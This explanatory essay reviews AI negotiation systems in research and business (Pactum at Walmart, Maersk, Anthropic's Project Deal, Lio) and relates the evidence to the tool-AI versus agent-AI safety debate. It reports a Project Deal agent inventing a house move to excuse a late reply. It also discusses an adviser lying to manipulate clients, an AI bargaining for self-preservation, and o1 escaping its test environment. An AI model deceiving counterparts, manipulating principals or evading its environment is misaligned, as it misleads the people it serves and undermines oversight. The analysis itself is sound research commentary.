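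The approval figures are probably too high, since fewer than half of the 434 people with usable records answered these questions. Two-thirds of those who viewed the history graph said it affected how they judged their opponent, and 61 per cent said it influenced their decisions. However, these answers did not correlate significantly with their scores or their satisfaction.

Some users welcomed the lack of face-to-face contact, apparently because it spared them a hard sell. Corporate suppliers later gave a similar reason for liking a chatbot.

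Kersten and Noronha describe Inspire as a prototype for training and research. The University of Hohenheim lists Negoisst as a current research project, and several of the project's more recent publications are about using games to teach negotiation. Most records of these two systems therefore come from exercises, in which nobody lost money on a bad deal.

### Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone

Autonomous negotiators have seen more use in business. The best-known case is Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. When the two began working together, Chain Store Age reported that Walmart had so many supplier contracts that its employees struggled to renegotiate them.

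The most often quoted results come from the early years. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an article from a professional association for supply-chain managers, repeats Forbes's report that the chatbot reached deals with 68 per cent of participating suppliers and saved an average of 3 per cent. In 2023, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributed to Pactum both the 3 per cent figure and the claim that the software had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously.

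Suppliers seem to have liked the system, although the figures vary. ASCM reports that more than 80 per cent found it straightforward and appreciated being able to consider an offer at their own pace. Fox Business reports that 75 per cent preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* gives that share as 82 per cent for one campaign about payment terms. An interview promoting Pactum in Procurement Magazine (June 2026) gives 80 per cent and adds that these suppliers thought the outcome fair.

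Several of these figures come from the seller of the software or from articles that promote it. The closing rate covers only suppliers who took part, so it leaves out any who ignored the invitation. Small suppliers may also have preferred the chatbot because they would probably have had nobody at Walmart to talk to otherwise. A supplier that depends on Walmart also has a reason to be polite about its software. The Thunderbird business school teaching case *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations* mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships and in balancing automation with personal contact.

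A deal can save Walmart money but leave Walmart and its supplier worse off in total. Suppose Walmart persuades a supplier to wait an extra 30 days for $40,000. If Walmart can borrow at 5 per cent a year, the delay is worth about $164 to it. If the supplier borrows at 12 per cent, the delay costs the supplier about $395, so their combined loss is about $230 unless the supplier gets something else in return. If Walmart instead paid 30 days early for a $280 discount, both would be better off. Walmart would count either deal as a success. Pactum's chief executive says that its negotiations benefit both sides, but the buyer's average savings don't show whether suppliers benefit too.

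In July 2026, Procurement Magazine reported that Walmart was still using Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts. A firm that keeps using a system for years presumably finds it worth the money, although trained buyers might get better terms.

MIT Sloan stated in June 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. But in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025), Revilla and Saenz, who have studied such systems for more than six years, describe only Walmart's, of these three, as fully autonomous. It negotiates, within set limits, the terms for replenishing frequently purchased, low-margin goods, and no person approves the result.

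Maersk uses AI to negotiate freight services, but a human expert approves the final agreement. The software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. For maintenance and operations contracts, Vodafone used what Revilla and Saenz call a semi-autonomous system, in which people kept control of critical decisions. Revilla and Saenz credit the system with significant savings but give no figure.

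### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents run a small second-hand market for its staff, and published the results in April 2026. Each of the 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office got a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system. Nobody could intervene or approve a purchase. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy such agents this way.

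The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. In a survey afterwards, 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like this. Fairness ratings averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). That is a good sign, but the average could be the same if half the deals cheated the buyer and half cheated the seller.

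The volunteers worked for the company that makes the agents and were spending money it had given them. They were also trading with colleagues, so few had much reason to be ruthless, and a public market would be a harder test.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. This is a proper randomised comparison, but it compares one delegate with another rather than with a person.

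In the mixed markets, people with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

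Most of this advantage probably came at someone else's expense, because a price that is better for the seller is worse for the buyer, and an agent that closes a deal quickly may take it from a slower agent.

People did not seem to notice which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. With so few people, this split could reflect chance or a real preference for Opus. They were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and might have cared more about which items they ended up with than about a few dollars. Still, a customer whose agent regularly loses $2.50 on a $12 item might not find out from using it.

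In Project Deal, instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it paid no less. But in the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues, results depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Project Deal's interviews may have evened out differences in how well people write prompts. Anthropic also tested only the effect of asking for aggression, while Imas and colleagues looked at the full instructions.

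The agents made some odd mistakes. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but the short interview had not brought up that he owned the snowboard. Another agent, arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, explained a late reply by falsely saying that it had been busy moving into a new home.

An approval step would have stopped the snowboard purchase. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average employee bought two or three things, so each could have checked their purchases in a few minutes at most. Approval would not have prevented the invented claim about a house move, because the other side would already have read it.

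### Deals too small for a person

Anthropic's agents traded things that cost $20 on average. Many people would rather keep such things than spend an evening haggling over them, and the strongest economic case for autonomous negotiators rests on deals of this kind. In 1998, Kersten and Noronha wrote that the web was bringing in people whose transactions had previously been too costly to consider, but they expected those people to negotiate for themselves with the help of software. Pactum argues for delegating such deals, offering to negotiate spending that was "never worth a buyer's hours".

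*a16z对话* (鲍), a Chinese news report on a podcast from October 2026, gives the account of Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents. According to Keil, large firms did not negotiate purchases under $50,000, so a supplier who billed $40,000 might face no haggling. He argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk, because it is better than not negotiating.

Suppose, using invented but plausible costs, that a buyer's time costs $1,200 per contract and the buyer saves an average of 4 per cent, while an agent costs $50 per contract and saves 2 per cent. The 2 per cent is roughly Walmart's average saving if its 3 per cent figure applies only to the 68 per cent of suppliers who reached a deal.

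| Value of the contract | Agent: saving minus cost | Person: saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$10 | −$1,120 |
| $10,000 | $150 | −$800 |
| $40,000 | $750 | $400 |
| $100,000 | $1,950 | $2,800 |

The person saves twice as much as the agent, but the firm gains more from the agent on any contract between $2,500 and $57,500. If advisory software halved the buyer's hours without affecting the savings, an advised person would be the better choice above $27,500. A $10,000 contract would still not be worth the buyer's time, because it would take $600 of that time to save $400.

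Keil's claim that the risk is almost zero holds best when the firm would otherwise pay the bill as it stands. If the agent fails, the old price still applies, and ordinary code can stop it from agreeing to a higher one. The agent can still offend a supplier or reveal what the firm would be willing to pay. The claim is weaker when agents start purchases themselves, because a bad purchase can be worse than none, as with the second snowboard. The agent also takes up suppliers' time. If 2,000 suppliers each spend an hour answering it, they spend 2,000 hours in total, while the buyer saves time.

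Lio's own customers act as if there is some risk. At first a person approves each step in negotiations worth $10,000 or $20,000, and customers extend the agent's authority to larger sums as they come to trust it. This early supervision uses up the staff time the agent is supposed to save, so it makes sense mainly for the sake of later contracts.

For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps expert engineers involved, and its software advises the human negotiators during the talks. If a supplier asks for 10 per cent more because oil has gone up by 10 per cent, the negotiators see a note that oil-based materials make up only 30 per cent of the part. Those figures justify an increase of 3 per cent, although Keil put it at about 4.

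For larger contracts, a firm needs to know whether its agent gets better terms than a skilled buyer. Walmart's 3 per cent saving doesn't show this, because there is no figure for what its staff would have saved on the same contracts. A firm with thousands of suppliers could test this by assigning a few hundred contracts at random to human buyers, with and without an adviser, and comparing the terms and the complaints a year later. It would lose money on many of the small contracts it gave to people, but it would learn how large a contract must be to justify a person's time.

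## What the evidence means for the debate over tool AI and agent AI

A firm deciding whether to use AI as an adviser or a delegate for its supply contracts faces a small version of the debate over tool AI and agent AI. Some want AI to inform people and leave the acting to them. Others expect AI that acts for itself to prevail, whatever people would prefer. The debate is mostly about systems far more capable than a purchasing program and the danger of losing control of them, but it also depends on claims about performance, such as how much people lose by taking advice instead of delegating, and whether that loss will lead them to delegate. Negotiation experiments can test some of these claims.

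### Display the move or make it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making future AI safe. The institute assumed that a very intelligent AI would be an agent with a goal to maximise, and tried to work out which goals would be harmless. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from switching on such an agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 leading experts had checked the design. He thought the institute had neglected a safer option, and gave the example of Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, while the user decides whether to take it.

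Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these steps in most software, so they can make a tool by replacing only the second. The adviser and delegate in the three-role trial differed in almost exactly this way. Some products let the user choose. Zhu and colleagues mention Claude Code, a coding program with one mode that only plans, one that asks before each edit and one that edits automatically.

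Some of Karnofsky's critics replied that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and explain what else it would like to collect, and that people could gradually stop reviewing these requests once they had seen that the process worked. The critics' objection has more force in negotiation than in route planning, because one of the main ways to find out what a seller wants is to make an offer and see how the seller responds. An adviser can recommend a revealing offer, but it learns nothing from that offer unless the buyer sends it.

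The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued against Karnofsky's proposal in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of Gwern's two main arguments is that people are slow. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the total time taken by the part that improves, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to work out an offer and the buyer takes 30 seconds to consider it. The program accounts for a quarter of the time, so even an instant program would make the buyer's side only 1.33 times as fast, while removing the buyer would make it four times as fast.

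Speed is a decisive advantage in share trading, one of Gwern's examples, but it matters much less in most contract talks. If the seller takes a day to reply, removing the 30 seconds the buyer takes to respond speeds up the negotiation by almost nothing. Delegation still saves the buyer's working time, which is why it makes most sense for small deals.

Gwern also describes how the human's role shrank in advanced chess, where people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly selected from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare the openings. Negotiators might similarly end up doing little more than entering preferences and limits before the talks. But the rules of chess define winning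 exactly, while a negotiating program needs its principal to specify what counts as a good outcome. Most of the students who entered a musician's preferences into Inspire got something wrong.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to try and which data to collect, and the essay treats this as the more important argument. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving answers. The proof assumes that the agent can learn to recognize when acting does not help. It also covers only performance, so it does not show that an agent is as safe as a tool.

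### Bounded services and predictors without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler rejected the assumption that highly capable AI has to take the form of one general agent. He pointed out that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. Many separate systems could provide these services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. However intelligent a translation program is, its only goal is to translate the sentence it receives, so gathering resources or protecting itself from being switched off would only waste effort. Drexler's services include "stable agent services", so a system can act on its own and still fit his account.

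Drexler also saw a danger in advice. Let $a$ be the probability that a client follows a recommendation, $V$ the value of the result if they do, and $V_0$ the value if they do not. Designers who optimise an adviser for results make it maximise

$$a\,V + (1-a)\,V_0,$$

which it can increase by manipulating the client. Suppose an adviser recommends the 65–65 package to the machine buyer, who would otherwise settle for the even split, worth 50. If the buyer is equally likely to follow the advice or ignore it, the expected result is 57.5 points. If the adviser falsely warns that the seller is about to walk away, and this raises the probability to 90 per cent, the expected result rises to 63.5.

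Drexler's remedy is to optimise advice only for $V$, its value if the client follows it. Here $V$ is 65 with or without the false warning, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. But he warned that competition could still favour advisers that are good at persuading people.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a more recent case against agents. They divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no lasting goals. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain its data with an inference machine that uses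 those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI by estimating the harm an agent's next action might cause and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, leads this work and helped set up the non-profit LawZero to pursue it. An article in Fortune (2026) contrasted his plan with the race to build agents that, among other things, "negotiate with other software". In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor that makes honest forecasts without pursuing goals of its own. Whether a buyer who consulted such a predictor could get deals as good as an agent's is a separate question.

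The machine buyer might ask a Scientist AI how likely the seller is to accept a middle price, fast delivery and a short warranty. The AI would estimate the likelihood without recommending an offer, and the buyer would decide what to do with the answer. By this standard, the adviser in the three-role trial was already partly an agent, because its prompt gave it a goal and it looked for moves that served it. Bengio and colleagues note that even a language model trained only to predict text behaves in a goal-directed way when its prompt gives it a goal at each turn.

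Very little code may separate a predictor from an agent. The Bayesian agents in the chip game estimated each offer's chance of acceptance, multiplied it by the gain and sent the offer with the highest result. Removing the sending step would turn the program into an adviser, and removing the multiplication as well would leave something close to a pure predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

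### A task that ends

A delegate that buys one machine acts without approval, but the buyer sets its aims, which cover three issues, and its work ends when the deal closes or the talks fail. The kind of agent that worries Bengio and colleagues can plan and act across almost any task, and may pursue goals that nobody gave it.

| System | Acts without approval | Source of its goal | When its work ends |
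|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor for one deal | No | It has none | After each answer |
| Adviser for one deal | No | The buyer's stated preferences | When the deal closes or the talks fail |
| Delegate for one deal | Yes | The buyer's stated preferences | When the deal closes or the talks fail |
| Standing purchasing agent | Yes | A general instruction to cut costs | No fixed date |

An experiment that compares an adviser with a delegate can measure how permission to act affects results within a task. If the delegate does better, that is evidence against the view that displaying a move is as good as making it. Drexler's view would not be undermined, because he would count the delegate as a service. Nor can such an experiment show that anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals, since it does not test one.

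Bengio and colleagues could also accept some delegates. They list narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and short planning horizons as ways to reduce the risks of agents. A delegate for one deal can do little except send, accept and reject offers, and it doesn't need to plan beyond the deadline. But if it runs on a language model, it has broad knowledge. The agent in Project Deal that made up a house move to excuse a late reply had a narrow task, but it drew on broader knowledge of how people make excuses.

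In all these trials, the agent also bargains for somebody else. Bengio and colleagues discuss an AI that wants to preserve itself and bargains with humanity on its own behalf. They expect such an agreement to last only as long as neither side is sure of winning a conflict. An agent's success in getting someone a good price for a used car provides no evidence about how negotiations between an AI and humanity would go.

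### Is analysis enough?

These arguments have implications for supply contracts, although none of them was a forecast about such contracts. If Karnofsky is right that a tool can be extraordinarily useful, good advice should give people most of the benefit of delegation. The turbocharger experiment supports this, since people with different priorities came very close to efficient deals with the software's help while making every decision themselves.

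In the chip game, whether the adviser provided most of the delegate's benefit depends on how one measures benefit. Adviser groups captured 87 per cent as much surplus as delegate groups, but groups without any AI captured 86 per cent as much. Measured as improvement over having no AI, the adviser's benefit was only about 7 per cent of the delegate's. The estimates are so uncertain that the true figure could be much higher, but the trial gives Karnofsky little support.

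Drexler argued that if AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry could pick one by instinct. The chip game shows that good suggestions are not enough if people do not ask for them or send them. But the adviser recommended one move at a time, so the trial did not test the menu of options Drexler had in mind.

### Does human approval lower the result?

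Gwern's chess example suggests that results should improve as people do less, but further figures from Zhu and colleagues make this doubtful for the chip game. When the model made every move for all three players in a simulation, it captured 0.595 of the maximum surplus. Groups of people with access to the delegate captured 0.621 while still making about half of the offers themselves. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing people altogether would have helped.

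The model's advantage over people is also less certain than the paper's phrase "super-human performance" implies. People without AI captured 0.537, and each average has a reported margin of 0.024. If these margins are standard errors, as they appear to be, the gap of 0.058 is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People's edits to the adviser's offers were small too. They reduced the number of chips in the trade in 49 per cent of cases and increased it in 37 per cent. The average change was a reduction of about half a chip, when offers made with AI typically involved 12 or 13. An edit can still spoil an offer by changing the price or the colour.

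The trial therefore suggests that a delegate can beat an adviser. It does not show that approval itself costs money, because people also had to request the advice and read it under time pressure.

None of this evidence tests Gwern's argument about learning, because the same model played all three roles. To test it, researchers could train one model by having it negotiate and another on records of people's negotiations, then use both as advisers. If the first gave better advice, that would support Gwern's argument even where people make every decision, because the tool they used would have gained its skill by acting as an agent.

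### Will people delegate anyway?

Gwern expects agents to spread because "agents are what users want". *Aren't AIs just tools?* is a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticised. The page similarly says that companies are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. In the chip game, however, the adviser was the more popular role. People had little experience of either role, but their answers do not support the claim that users want agents.

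People did not delegate more over time either. Over the three rounds, their use of AI to make offers stayed fairly steady, and their use of it to answer offers declined, in all three roles. Three rounds are too few to reveal a lasting habit. Still, if delegation were plainly better for the person who chose it, its use would probably have risen somewhat.

Competition could override such preferences, but only if delegating gives a principal an advantage over rivals. The chip game does not clearly show such an advantage, since players who did not use the delegate did at least as well as those who did. Outside the laboratory, the penalty for being labelled AI would also reduce the incentive to delegate. Competitive pressure to delegate is clearest for deals too small to be worth an employee's time.

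Drexler expected speed and quality to push people towards AI control of tactical moves, but thought senior decision-makers would keep strategic choices. The business records fit this quite well, since Walmart leaves routine goods to software and Lio's customers keep engineers involved in their largest contracts. However, these are only a few firms and the technology is young. This division of labour could be a stage on the way to the outcome Gwern predicts.

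Even if competition favours agents, that does not mean people should build them without restraint. The two sides agree more about what will happen than about how to respond. Karnofsky considered the argument that developers would race to launch agents and concluded that this called for security measures to stop them. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition selects for more autonomous AI, and call for international coordination. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

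### What the games leave out

Players in the chip game were anonymous and had no further dealings with each other. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the even swaps people like to propose may build trust that benefits them later, so a delegate could earn more now by using up goodwill. If so, people's caution partly serves future dealings, and the experiment could not capture that benefit.

The long-term effect of negotiating agents on goodwill is mostly conjecture, because no experiment described here followed the same negotiators from one contract to the next over months or years. The nearest evidence is mixed. In the three-player bargaining game, the penalty for the AI label did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same opponents. But Maersk's software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, which would be surprising if it were steadily destroying goodwill.

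Accountability is also missing from the trial. If a delegate signs a ruinous contract, it may be unclear whether to blame the manager who used it, the firm that sold it or the developer of the model. Zhu and colleagues argue that a professional may sensibly keep control for this reason. That would make the preference for an adviser more reasonable than it looks in a game where the worst outcome is a smaller bonus. The explanation is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it because it did not vary who would have to answer for a bad trade.

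Goals can also change during the talks. A buyer may discover that the factory can wait for delivery, or may want staff training only after the seller mentions it. Some Inspire users did change their ratings while negotiating, but this is weak evidence that their real preferences had changed. Most of the experiments could not test whether preferences change, because the researchers fixed them at the start. A delegate could stop and ask, but each question takes up some of the time that delegating was meant to save.

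### A better adviser, or an obedient user?

A better interface might close the gap between adviser and delegate. Zhu and colleagues propose showing users the AI's track record, or starting with a coach and offering a delegate once users have learned to trust the AI. Trials of the Pocket Negotiator's clickable graph and the tenants' coloured grid are evidence that the display matters. There is no evidence yet that a redesigned adviser can match a delegate running on the same model.

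An interface can also narrow the gap by getting people to accept more of the advice, good and bad. Gwern warns that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and compares such users to drivers who blindly follow GPS directions. A buyer who approves everything has in effect delegated the negotiation, so the average result may improve, but the tool loses the human check that was supposed to make it safer.

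Drexler's distinction suggests a stricter test, in which researchers could insert some bad recommendations among the good ones and count how many of each people accept. A better adviser would increase acceptance of the good recommendations without increasing acceptance of the bad ones. If both increased, the interface would only have made people more willing to follow any recommendation.

### From one deal to the next

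A bounded delegate could also gradually become an open-ended agent. A firm might first let software renegotiate payment terms, then choose suppliers, then decide what to stock. Each extension could be sensible by itself, yet the firm could end up with a system that remembers every supplier, works indefinitely to lower costs and affects much of the business. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warned that harmful agent-like behaviour might arise from the interaction of many services, even if none of them was dangerous alone.

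There is some evidence for the early steps. Lio's customers let its agents handle larger sums as they come to trust them, though this is according to the man who runs the company. The later steps are conjecture, at least for negotiation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their site that the change can also come from within the model, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This example is a reason to watch what a purchasing agent does outside its instructions, but it does not show that negotiating contracts gives a model new goals.

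A company can strengthen the boundary by giving each delegate one contract, a spending limit and an expiry date. Drexler suggests using fixed copies of a system that carry no memory from one problem to the next, which would stop a delegate from developing plans across deals. A separate program, like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, could check each proposed offer and block anything outside the task.

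These limits may lead to worse deals. If Maersk's software did better in later rounds because it remembered the supplier's earlier behaviour, a delegate that starts afresh each time would lose that advantage. The firm could give each delegate only a short record of past prices, then compare the deals made with and without the full history to find out how much confining each delegate to a single deal worsens the results.
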